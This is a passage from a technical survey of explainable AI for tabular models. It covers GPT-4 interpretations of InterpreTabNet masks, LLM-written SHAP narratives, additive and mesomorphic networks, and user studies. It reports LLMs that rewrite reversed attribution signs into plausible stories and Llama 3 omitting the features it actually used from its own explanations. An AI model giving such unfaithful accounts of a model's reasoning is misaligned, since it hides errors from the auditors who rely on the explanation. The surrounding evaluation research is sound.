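Si and colleagues asked 20 master's and doctoral students with a background in machine learning which of five figures best showed the important features. The students did not know which method had produced each figure. Thirteen chose InterpreTabNet, three chose TabNet, and the other four chose figures from three other models. Random choices would have given each figure about four votes, so the preference is real, even in such a small group. It is also expected, since InterpreTabNet's masks came from a search for masks with a few clear features. The students could not judge whether those features were correct.

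A second survey compared GPT-4's text about InterpreTabNet with its text about TabNet, and asked which interpretation was more relevant and reasonable. The vote was 12 to 8 for InterpreTabNet. If every student had tossed a coin, 12 or more votes for it would still occur with probability

$$\sum_{k=12}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\Big(\frac{1}{2}\Big)^{20}\approx 0.25.$$

A result that chance alone produces a quarter of the time is very weak evidence.

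The comparison was also uneven. For TabNet, the researchers' prompt described the first mask as having "barely any main features highlighted" and the last as one with "difficulties in discerning the important features". GPT-4 wrote that these difficulties "suggest a complexity in determining clear predictors by this stage", which presented the researchers' trouble in reading a picture as a finding about income. Slightly surprisingly, eight students still preferred this text.

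### Checks on GPT-4's understanding

Si and colleagues anticipated the objection that GPT-4 merely rephrases its prompt and ran several checks. In the simplest, they asked GPT-4 what a feature mask is. It gave a good definition, but it could have learned that from a textbook.

The check on artificial data is less demanding than it looks, because the prompt gave GPT-4 the formula for the label and told it to analyse the formula's effect. The check used the Syn1 table, where the label depends on the product of two features. The prompt also listed the first feature for one mask, the second for the next and both for the last. GPT-4 replied that the interaction of the two features is vital, which it could have taken straight from the formula.

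Si and colleagues found no mistakes or invented statements in the answer, but they overlooked an error even though they had the correct answer available. GPT-4 also wrote that each feature is significant on its own, which is false because only the product of the features matters. It apparently inferred individual effects because two of the masks showed one feature each, which is an easy mistake to make when reading a mask.

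Si and colleagues then varied the prompt while keeping the same census masks. With the least detailed instructions, GPT-4 gave the four masks the uninformative labels "Primary", "Secondary", "Tertiary" and "Quaternary". With more detailed instructions, it produced phrases such as "Marital bonds" and "Capital growth". The original prompt produced the longest and most interpretive text, which they take as a sign of understanding beyond rephrasing. But because the masks did not change, the additional depth came from the prompt and GPT-4's general knowledge.

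In another variation, GPT-4 was told to answer as an economist about the census table and as a physician about the diabetes table. The answers resembled the originals, which the paper counts as robustness. But GPT-4 had the same lists and column names each time, and it could repeat a false statement as consistently as a true one.

In the most informative check, GPT-4 received no masks, only the names of the 14 census columns, and had to pick the most important ones. It returned all 14 in one attempt and chose eight in another: age, years of education, marital status, occupation, relationship, capital gain, capital loss and hours per week. Si and colleagues call this selection inaccurate and too long.

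GPT-4's list is long, but whether it is inaccurate depends on what it is compared with. It contains the top seven features in the SHAP ranking that Arık and Pfister printed for the same table, if years of education counts as education. The InterpreTabNet masks highlight work class and race, which are tenth and twelfth in that ranking. The ranking describes a different model, so it doesn't prove the masks wrong. But the check does show that GPT-4 can write a sensible account of the census data without any mask, so such an account is poor evidence that the mask contributed to it.

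### Stories built on SHAP scores

Other researchers give the language model attribution scores instead of masks. The sign of a SHAP score shows whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, which a mask does not show. XAIstories, by David Martens and colleagues, uses this approach. So does Explingo, by Alexandra Zytek and colleagues, which has one language model write the text and another grade it. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes a software package that sends ChatGPT SHAP values and background about the application, and lets the user request an explanation for the general public or for experts.

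A language model can write a description, which lists features and scores, or a narrative, which connects them into a story. Cedro and Martens (2026) draw this distinction in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, and argue that people reason in stories and that a list leaves readers to assemble the story themselves. Their example is a 22-year-old who rents a home and wants to borrow 3,632 euros for a car. The size of the loan has a score of +0.13 towards bad credit risk. Age has a score of −0.12, and renting, the purpose of the loan and sex together have −0.10.

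The description lists these numbers in order. According to the narrative, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount", after which age pulls the assessment back and the remaining features soften it further. The narrative is much more pleasant to read, and the directions it gives are correct. But SHAP scores don't contain an order of events, because each score is an average over many possible orders of the features, so the model may not have started with the credit amount. Cedro and Martens want explanations to have a beginning, middle and end and to describe causes and effects. A language model that follows this advice has to add any of these elements that the scores don't provide.

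Their measures of quality don't detect such additions. One of them, for instance, uses perplexity, which is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity of shuffled sentences}-\text{perplexity of the original}}{\text{perplexity of the original}}.$$

Shuffling disrupts a connected story more than a list, so a high value indicates a story. A well-told story about the wrong features would presumably score just as well. Cedro and Martens similarly note that empty, repetitive text can score as high as meaningful text, or higher, on older measures of language quality.

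### How often the stories are wrong

To check accuracy, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, had several language models each write a story of about ten sentences from a table of the four features with the largest SHAP scores for a row. GPT-4o then read each story without seeing the scores and recorded the rank, sign and value the story gave for each feature, and a program compared these with the table. The method is fairly reliable, since it flagged all 60 stories in which the researchers had planted errors and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct stories written by people.

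In a second experiment, they reversed the order of importance and all the signs before giving the table to the model. A model that followed this input would get every sign wrong relative to the original scores. The ranges in the next table come from four repetitions with 60 stories each.

| Writer | Correct rank | Correct sign | Correct value | Original sign despite reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
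| GPT-4o | 90–98% | 98–99% | 96–99% | 29–31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82–83% | 96% | 99–100% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88–91% | 98–99% | 98% | 24–27% |
| Mistral Large | 84–87% | 98–100% | 98–99% | 15–18% |
| People | 94–97% | 97–98% | 93–95% | not tested |

With correct tables, the language models did about as well as the researchers who wrote the human versions, but made somewhat more errors in rank. With reversed tables, they restored the original sign for 15% to 31% of the features, compared with about 4% expected from their ordinary error rate. In a table about school students, this happened most often for the number of courses a student had failed. The reversed table implied that failing courses helps a student to pass, and the models often wrote the opposite.

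Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the language models were making an unreasonable input sound plausible. This is a serious fault in an explanation, because auditors most need to know about unreasonable behaviour. If the bank's network had wrongly learned that missed payments reduce the risk of default, SHAP would give them a negative score, but the language model might report it as positive. The explanation would then be more convincing than an accurate one and would hide the network's error.

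Stronger models and an automatic check can remove many of the ordinary errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) deliberately started with the worst of four sets of stories, 100 written by a DeepSeek model about predictions in five tables. These stories had 90% of the ranks, 96% of the signs and 99% of the values right, but 31 contained at least one error. Each story contains up to twelve such statements, so even a low error rate per statement affects many stories.

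They then had a second program list the errors and asked a language model to rewrite the story, for up to three rounds in the main experiments. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty stories fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. The checker counted 30 at the start instead of 31 because extraction from text isn't perfectly consistent. A simple message that named the faulty feature worked better than detailed repair instructions, which left 8 or 9 faulty stories. Adding a style adviser made the ranks less accurate on four of the five tables.

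These tests compare a story with the SHAP table, so they don't detect errors in the SHAP scores. They also don't check the reasons that the language model adds. For example, if a story correctly states that missed payments raised B's risk and then explains that people who miss payments are careless, the checker finds no error.

Other studies measure how much of the explanation the story covers. *NEURON* (2026) describes a system for clinical predictions. The features mentioned in its stories accounted for 94% of the total SHAP score over 30 runs. The stories scored 0.79 on a scale for how well an explanation helps people make sense of a prediction, while the raw SHAP output scored 0.27. However, a story can mention every important feature and still get the relationships between them wrong.

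### Leakage in a language model's own explanations

The systems above start from scores that another program computed. A language model can also make a prediction itself and then name the inputs behind it, and Puli and colleagues found that this produces leakage too. They tested Llama 3 on short film reviews in which one adjective describes the writer's day and another describes the film. The control feature is a second sentence, which is either an ending ("that is it") or an instruction to swap the adjectives.

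Llama 3 was prompted to classify a review as positive or not and to select the words that mattered, including every word on which it based its selection. In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film was "hollow", and Llama 3 selected "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected "resplendent". It had clearly used the second sentence, but in more than 70% of the data it selected the right adjective and left that sentence out of its selection.

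The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69, the lowest score possible without leakage. Puli and colleagues conclude that avoiding leakage may require an extensive search for better prompts, or further training guided by STRIPE-X.

A text about applicant B could leave out employment for two reasons. The mask may omit it, or the mask may include it and the language model may still mention only savings and missed payments, since these sound like reasons for a rejection. STRIPE-X can test a list of selected words, but Puli and colleagues leave extending it to free text for future work, so nobody can yet test a paragraph this way.

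### Separating description from invention

A first test is to replace the highlighted features with randomly chosen ones, have the language model generate a second text from this false mask, and ask readers which text came from the network's real mask. If readers do no better than chance, the text conveys little about the mask, however reasonable it sounds. Si and colleagues didn't try this, though they would have learned more from it than from asking students which text they preferred.

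*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this type on stories about SHAP scores. A tree-based model predicted a household's weekly electricity use. The judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 standing in for human readers, had to estimate the size of each prediction's error. Some judges received the story for the right week, some a story about a different week, and some no story.

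| Story | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Either story raised the judges' confidence slightly, the wrong one nearly as much as the right one. The judges had the SHAP scores in every condition, so a correct story could add little information, but a story about the wrong week should have made a careful reader suspicious.

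In a further experiment, Lukassen and colleagues altered the inputs so that they no longer fitted the season, for example by giving winter weeks implausibly low past consumption. The two language models acting as judges recognised 30% of the resulting predictions as unreliable without a story and only 15% with one. The stories described the SHAP scores faithfully but made bad predictions sound sensible, so fidelity to the scores doesn't protect a reader when the model is given inputs it can't handle. People might react differently, and results for electricity use may not apply to lending.

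In another test, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) excluded protected attributes, such as a person's sex or ethnic group, when training the predictive model. These attributes can't have a SHAP score, so if an explanation mentions one, the language model must have introduced it. The same method would work for masks. A bank could tell GPT-4 about a column that the bank's network never received and count how often GPT-4's explanations mention it.

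The opposite test would be to hide the column names. If the prompt labels the census features A to N, GPT-4 can still report which ones recur, but it can't use what it learned in training about marriage and income. Any claim it makes only when the names are visible did not come from the mask.

None of this identifies which sentence is false. To find out, one has to split the text into claims and test each on the network. Suppose GPT-4 writes this about applicant B: "The masks highlight missed payments and savings. B's missed payments raise the risk, especially because savings are low. Self-employed people often have irregular incomes."

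| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The masks highlight missed payments and savings | Compare with B's masks |
| Missed payments raise B's risk | Set them to zero and rerun the whole network |
| Low savings strengthen the effect | Change each feature alone and then both |
| Self-employed people often have irregular incomes | Look at data on incomes, which can't show whether the network uses this fact |

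The third claim is the kind for which Si and colleagues brought in GPT-4, because a mask can't show how features depend on each other. Testing it takes four predictions. Let $f(m,s)$ be the network's log-odds of default for B's actual missed payments $m$ and savings $s$, and let $m'$ and $s'$ be zero missed payments and average savings. The interaction is

$$\big[f(m,s)-f(m',s)\big]-\big[f(m,s')-f(m',s')\big].$$

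If the network predicts a risk of 60% for B, 40% without the missed payments, 45% with average savings and 35% with both changes, the first bracket is 0.81 and the second is 0.42. Missed payments then raise the log-odds by 0.39 more when savings are low than when they are average, so the claim is correct for B. If the two brackets were equal, the connection GPT-4 described would not exist in the network's predictions for B.

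Such tests have the usual weakness that changing one column can create an applicant unlike any real person. They also require claims that could be false, and nobody can test whether a feature offers "nuanced insight", as GPT-4 wrote about the census table. A bank would have to instruct the language model to name a feature, a direction and a comparison in every claim about the network. The bank could then check each claim against the network's own predictions and return the failed ones for rewriting, as He and Martens do with errors about SHAP scores.

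## What a list of features leaves out, and models that supply it

Two banks each use a model that selects income and debt for every applicant. The first model approves a loan when income exceeds debt, and the second model approves it when income does not exceed debt.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Mask in both models | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 52,000 | 20,000 | income, debt | approve | reject |
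| E | 30,000 | 45,000 | income, debt | reject | approve |

The masks are correct, stable and free of leakage. They are also identical, although the two models disagree about every applicant.

Knowing the decision as well as the mask still leaves several possible rules. If income and debt are each either high or low, 16 rules can turn them into a yes or no, and 10 of these use both features. Suppose the bank approves somebody with a high income and a low debt. Five of the ten rules fit this decision. Under one, the bank approves only this combination. Under three others, it approves this combination and two of the remaining three. Under the fifth, it approves whenever exactly one of the two features is high. With three high-or-low features, 109 rules that use all three fit a single decision, and with exact amounts of money the number of possible rules is unlimited.

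Subhash and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. Some explanations, such as a small decision tree, let a person work out an output from an input, but a list of features does not. Several kinds of model supply what the list lacks, each with its own drawbacks.

### Direction and size

A linear formula would separate the two banks at once, because income would have a positive weight at the first bank and a negative one at the second. A single formula for all applicants is often too simple, however. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, therefore train a network that outputs a new linear formula for each row. The name comes from chemistry, where a mesomorphic substance is in between two phases, as a liquid crystal is. For a yes-or-no task, the log-odds are

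$$w_0(x)+\sum_j w_j(x)\,x_j,$$

where a deep network computes all the weights $w_j$ from the row $x$. The contribution of feature $j$ is the weight times the value, which is what a mask weight fails to provide. For applicant B, the network might output an intercept of −0.4 and these weights:

| Feature | Standardised value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
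| Savings | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Age | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.4, which corresponds to a default probability of 60%. B can see that the missed payments and the low savings both counted against the application, and that the missed payments counted three times as much.

This does little harm to accuracy. On 35 classification tables, Kadra and colleagues found no significant difference between their network and either CatBoost or an ordinary network of the same design. Their network did significantly better than TabNet. On three artificial tables, its contributions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.999 with Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 for TabNet's masks. Unlike Shapley values, masks have no sign, which may explain much of the gap.

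The formula for one row applies only roughly to similar rows. In a small test with two classes, Kadra and colleagues applied each point's formula to its ten nearest neighbours from each class, and the formulas classified 84% of these neighbours correctly. As with TICL³, B's age could change all the weights while its own contribution stays at zero.

A more serious problem is that many formulas give the same prediction. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true weights are 1 and 3 and the feature values are 2 and 4. The correct total is $1\times2+3\times4=14$, but weights of 7 and 0 also give 14. Training rewards only the correct total, so it doesn't favour the true weights.

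Kadra and colleagues also penalise the sum of the absolute weights to keep formulas short, which makes the problem worse. For a given total, the penalty is smallest when the whole total comes from the feature with the largest value. For B, a weight of 0.2 on missed payments gives the same 0.4 as the formula above, and the penalty falls from 1.1 to 0.2. B's savings would disappear from the explanation. If all of an applicant's values lie within one standard deviation of the average, the penalty is smallest when the whole total comes from the intercept, as if no feature mattered.

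Nearly the same thing happened when Hammer and colleagues trained the network on data from the formula $1+x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ with a little noise. For one test row, the true effects of the two features were 0.67 and 0.90, but the network's weights were −0.005 and 0.009. Its predictions were still almost as good as the noise allowed.

Their remedy is to check each formula on nearby points. For a row $x$, the training program creates $K$ artificial neighbours $\tilde{x}_k$, each partway between $x$ and another training row with the same label, and adds the penalty

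$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f(\tilde{x}_k)-w_0(x)-\sum_j w_j(x)\,\tilde{x}_{kj}\Big)^2,$$

where $f$ is the network's actual prediction. A formula that puts everything in the intercept predicts the same value for all the neighbours, so it incurs a penalty wherever the network's predictions differ. With this change the weights were 0.66 and 0.91, very close to the truth. On seven real tables the average AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.818, though plain logistic regression, with one formula for everybody, reached 0.820.

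The improved weights still don't show interactions. In the example above, the effect of $x_1$ is $1+x_2$. The network's 0.66 is a good estimate for this row, but a reader can't tell from it that the effect depends on $x_2$.

### Shapes and thresholds

A weight also describes a straight line, while lenders often use thresholds. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give each feature its own small network and add up the outputs:

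$$\text{log-odds}=\beta+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d).$$

Each $f_j$ depends on one feature, so a person can plot it as a curve. The curve for missed payments might have these values:

| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to log-odds of default | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The jump lies between one and two missed payments. B's log-odds would have been 0.1 lower with two missed payments instead of three, but 1.1 lower with one. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the curves describe exactly how the model computes a prediction, whereas most explanations are approximations. Their curve for real Californian house prices also jumps sharply at the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles.

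Explainable boosting machines use the same kind of sum but build each curve from decision trees. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), training cycles through the features for up to ten thousand rounds, fitting a small tree to the remaining errors using one feature at a time. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) develops measures of uncertainty for the curves. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate explainable boosting machine first and then letting experts add or remove terms, even if this lowers accuracy.

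Agarwal and colleagues measured the price of additivity on several datasets. The figures below are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Model | House prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.492 | 3.324 |

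The neural additive model's error was 14% higher than the unrestricted network's for house prices but only 5% higher for credit scores, a modest loss of accuracy in exchange for curves that anyone can inspect.

An additive model can lose much more accuracy when features interact. It can learn nothing from Syn1, where only the product of two features matters. In the loan table, missed payments matter only for self-employed people, but an additive model has to use the same missed-payments curve for self-employed and salaried people.

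Explainable boosting machines can include terms for pairs of features, such as employment and missed payments, and a person can view each of these terms as a coloured grid. The loan table has 15 possible pairs and a table with 100 columns has 4,950, so programs have to choose which pairs to include. Pairs are not enough for Syn4, which needs a term with three features because feature 11 determines whether the product of features 1 and 2 matters.

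Even exact curves can mislead somebody who wants to learn about the data. If income and savings rise and fall together, part of one curve can move to the other with almost no effect on predictions. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated an outcome that depends directly on three features, one of which was mostly determined by a fourth. Neural additive models had an average error of 0.528 with the three correct features and 0.539 when the fourth replaced the one it mostly determines, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues favour showing experts several equally good models instead of one. That would suit an economist who studies default, but B needs the curves of the model that made the decision.

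### A guarantee that the features suffice

Suppose the first bank tells applicant D that an income of 52,000 was enough for approval. Whether this is true depends on which values D's debt is allowed to take. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) calls a set of features a sufficient reason if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same when the other features change, and it distinguishes three versions of this definition.

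| Version | What happens to the debt | Is D's income enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | It takes one fixed value, such as 30,000 | Yes |
| Probabilistic | It varies as it does among people with D's income | Yes, if a large enough share of them owe less than 52,000 |
| Robust | It may take any value in a permitted range | Yes if the range ends at 40,000, no if it reaches 60,000 |

Their method, sufficient subset training, builds one network with two outputs: a prediction from the complete input, and a score for each feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the list. The training program then keeps the listed values, replaces the others and runs the network again. Training minimises

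$$L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda L_{\text{faith}}+\xi L_{\text{card}},$$

where the first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises predictions that change after the replacement, and the third penalises long lists. For the robust version, the program searches for the replacement values most likely to change the prediction.

On handwritten digits, the robust lists averaged about 11 of 784 pixels, and for 99.3% of the lists the search found no values that would change the prediction. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this was true of only 80.9%, and accuracy fell by 4.7%. The experiments used images and text, not tables. They also don't prove that the lists are robust, since a search can miss values that would change a prediction.

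When random values replaced the other pixels, a list of about five pixels was enough for 99.1% of the digits. This is suspiciously few, because the network trains on its own selections and could learn a code like the one L2X used. The list would then be sufficient for that network but useless to a reader.

Proving that a list suffices is possible but slow. For ordinary networks, finding the smallest such list can take a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of features, and each check is a hard problem. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that the task is much easier for additive models. Its algorithm computes how far each feature could push the score towards the opposite decision within the permitted range, and sorts the features by this amount.

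Suppose an applicant's score is 0.95 above the threshold for approval.

| Feature | Largest possible drop in the score |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.2 |
| Years in job | 0.3 |
| Income | 0.4 |
| Savings | 0.7 |
| Missed payments | 1.2 |

The first three drops add up to 0.9, which is not enough to reverse the decision. Adding savings would raise the total to 1.6, which is enough. The smallest sufficient list is therefore savings and missed payments. A simpler method removes features in an arbitrary order as long as the removals cannot reverse the decision. If it removes savings first, it can then remove only age, which leaves three features on the list.

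Plotted curves alone don't give this guarantee. The paper notes that, in a table of credit applicants, a user might conclude that one feature is enough for a good result, when small changes in two others could reverse it.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that once a model includes interactions between features, finding the smallest list is again as hard in the worst case as for unrestricted networks, even if each term contains only a small, fixed number of features. The problem remains manageable if there are few interactions and they overlap little.

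They also offer a faster but more cautious test. Suppose savings appear in two terms, which contribute −2 and 3 if savings are low, and 3 and −2 if savings are high. The total is 1 either way, so savings could be left off the list. The cautious test keeps savings on the list because it adds the lowest value of each term and gets −4, even though savings can't be low in one term and high in the other. Its lists are always sufficient but can be longer than necessary. On nine benchmarks, the two methods produced much shorter lists than arbitrary removal did.

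A short sufficient list can be a poor guide to action. Subhash and colleagues write that a loan applicant who acts on the listed features should see the outcome change. Suppose a bank rejects everyone who has missed more than one payment or has savings below 2,000. B fails both tests, but failing either one guarantees rejection, so the smallest correct list contains only one feature. If that feature is savings and B saves another 1,000, the bank will still reject B because of the missed payments.

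### Similar cases and steps of the computation

Loan officers may also want to compare B with earlier borrowers. ProtoGate, which Xiangjian Jiang and colleagues presented in 2024 for biomedical tables, selects features for each row, masks the rest, and then classifies the row by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the training data. A bank that used it could show B five earlier borrowers with similar savings and missed payments, three of whom defaulted. Their outcomes indicate whether B's values for the selected features, taken together, counted for or against the loan, and B can dispute whether the cases are comparable. But five cases don't show where a threshold lies, and they may contain personal information that the bank can't disclose.

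Tabular foundation models also use earlier cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes TabPFN's final step as a vote among the training rows' labels, weighted by the attention each row receives. TabICL, a similar model, chooses the class whose typical internal representation is closest to that of the new row. In TabPFN, attention had a correlation of only 0.34 with the similarity between the rows, and in TabICL the correlation was below 0.08 at every stage. A list of the borrowers who most influenced B's prediction might therefore include people who don't resemble B at all.

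A feature list also omits the steps by which the model combined the values, and the order of TabNet's masks is not a reliable guide to those steps. Researchers have begun to look for them inside tabular foundation models. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports evidence of structured computation in TabPFN's internal representations. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines which components of TabPFN-2.5 cause specific computations and in which layers, and *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studies how inference proceeds in tabular foundation models. This research concerns how the models work in general, and explaining why a particular applicant got a particular answer would take further work.

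### What readers take a list to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that a list can be faithful in the usual sense and still mislead. They discuss models that highlight words in a text and then classify the text from those words alone. Researchers call the highlights faithful because the predictor received nothing else. But people also attribute intentions to the source of an explanation. They may take the highlights as a summary that the model based its decision on, or as evidence that it chose afterwards to support a decision.

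But the selector may in effect make the prediction first and then select words to match it, as in the prediction-based pattern of leakage. The words are then not a summary, because the prediction may rest on other words. They are not reliable evidence either, because nothing requires them to support the prediction in a way a person would recognise. In one experiment, a classifier that received only the positions of the highlighted words, not the words themselves, correctly predicted a model's output on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

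Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model predicts from the whole text before a selector chooses words. A program then checks that the model gives the same answer from those words alone.

| What a reader may assume about the listed features | Select, then predict | Predict, select, verify |
|---|---|---|
| They support the decision | not guaranteed | guaranteed |
| They are enough for the decision | not guaranteed | guaranteed |
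| The model chose them before deciding | not guaranteed | false |
| They include everything that influenced the decision | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

The new order avoids the loss of accuracy that often comes with predicting from a selection, because the prediction uses every feature. But it can no longer show that the unselected features had no influence, which is what matters most to an auditor. A bank could verify that missed payments and savings are enough to reject B, and age could still have influenced the decision.

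The criticism applies to any selector that reads the whole row before choosing. SUWR, which appeared later, avoids the problem because its list includes everything that influenced the decision. Even then, people who receive a list of reasons with a rejection will probably assume that every item counted against them. But if B's list contains employment, savings and missed payments, the savings may have helped B's application.

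### Why this decision and not another

Jacovi and Goldberg draw on Tim Miller's 2019 survey of how people explain things to each other. Miller concludes that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the first. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good answer to why Elmo drank at all, but not to why he chose water over tea. Explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes out of many and don't expect a complete account.

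B could ask at least three different questions about the same rejection.

| B's question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the bank reject me instead of approving me? | With no missed payments, you would have been approved |
| Why me and not a salaried person with the same figures? | You are self-employed |
| Why this year and not last year? | Your savings have fallen since then |

The correct mask contains employment, savings and missed payments in every case. It is selective, as Miller's account requires, but it selects the features needed for the prediction rather than those that distinguish B from the case B has in mind. An additive model does better here because the difference between two applicants' scores is the sum of the differences between their values on each feature's curve.

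Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a way to get contrasts from lists. The user names the outcome they expected and the features they believe support it. If the model gives that outcome from those features alone, a program searches for the smallest set of other features that restores the actual decision when added. B might think that an income of 38,000 and 12 years in the job justify approval. The bank runs the model on these two features and gets an approval. The program then searches the 15 possible combinations of the other four features, and might find that adding missed payments alone turns the approval into a rejection. B then knows that the model treated income and years in the job as favourable, but that missed payments outweighed them.

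The procedure needs a model that can handle partial rows, and the search becomes slow with many features. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the procedure with news articles that a model had misclassified. The model had filed a business story about a flaw in Siemens phones under science and technology. It classified the story correctly when the headline was removed, but adding back any one of three words from the headline restored the mistake. For a developer looking for the cause of an error, this is much more useful than a list of important words.

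### When a list is enough

Some questions don't require direction, shape or contrast. If a bank must not use age, an auditor needs to know only whether age affected a decision. With SUWR, a program can quickly search the lists of 30,000 applicants for "age". If age is absent from all of them, it had no influence on any decision. If it appears in 40, the auditor can examine those 40. Murdoch and colleagues note that when the purpose is to enforce fairness, an accurate description of what the model has learned can matter more than predictive accuracy. A list can be accurate in this sense even though it leaves out a great deal.

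The bank could instead remove the age column. Lists are more useful when a feature is acceptable for some applicants and not for others, or when the auditor had no part in building the model. Neither approach catches features that stand in for age. Years in the job tend to increase with age, so a model without an age column may still treat older people differently.

Errors in the data are often easy to find from a list of features. Suppose the loan table contains the date of the last collection letter, which staff enter only after a borrower has stopped paying. A model trained on this column will do very well on old loans and badly on new applicants. Anyone who knows the bank's procedures will recognise the mistake when they see the column on the list, without needing to know its weight or sign.

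Lists are also short. A list for one applicant may have four features, while an additive model of a table with 100 columns can have 100 curves and hundreds of pair terms. If a list is supposed to be complete, a feature missing from it should have had no effect, and the bank can easily test this by changing the feature's value and rerunning the model.

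## What people can do with feature lists

An explanation can be faithful but useless to the person who receives it. Researchers measure usefulness by testing whether explanations help people predict a model's output, notice its mistakes, or make better decisions with it. Some studies, like the two small surveys on InterpreTabNet, only ask people which explanation they prefer.

None of the three experiments described below tested a mask from TabNet or another selector. Most of their explanations contained weights, directions or curves as well as feature names, so the results are only indirect evidence about masks.

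### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, with or without the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight features of each. Those who had the model also saw the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied between them. In the first experiment, 252 people had no model, and the rest were split into four groups.

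| Formula | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Uses bathrooms and floor area | 248 people | 247 people |
| Uses all eight features | 247 people | 256 people |

The two-feature formula with hidden weights is closest to a feature list. For each of twelve apartments, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula with its weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They could see that the model adds \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot, which they could not have learned from a list of the two features. But they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature formula with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

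The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds \$700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much in such a small apartment. People who saw the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who didn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, those who saw the weights also estimated the price less accurately, and people without any model did best. A second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results.

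Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but with the warning there was no significant difference. The difference had also disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model.

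In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices, which could be an argument for short lists. But people who look only at a short list can miss the model's mistakes. The two-feature formula overpriced the last apartment because it ignored the number of bedrooms, and no one could have noticed this from the two listed features alone. A loan officer who reads a mask should therefore also look at the rest of the application, preferably before seeing the model's answer.

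### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a neural network's output. One of their two datasets was Adult Census Income, and the participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

They used two tasks. In forward simulation, a person studies some rows with explanations and then predicts the output for new rows. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a row, its output and the explanation, and predicts the output after some values change. For example, the person might predict whether the bank would still reject applicant B if B had savings of 9,000.

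Every student did the task first without explanations and then with them. Hase and Bansal chose the rows so that the network was wrong on half of them, so students could not succeed by guessing a person's real income. Without explanations, students correctly predicted 70.7% of the network's outputs for the census table. The next table shows the change in accuracy with each type of explanation, in percentage points, and students' average rating of how well that type showed the reasons for an output.

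| Explanation | What it contains | Change in accuracy | Rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five features with signed weights | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.36 |
| Decision boundary | A series of changes that reverses the output | +5.3 ± 10.1 | 4.61 |
| Anchor | Conditions that make the output very likely | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 4.99 |
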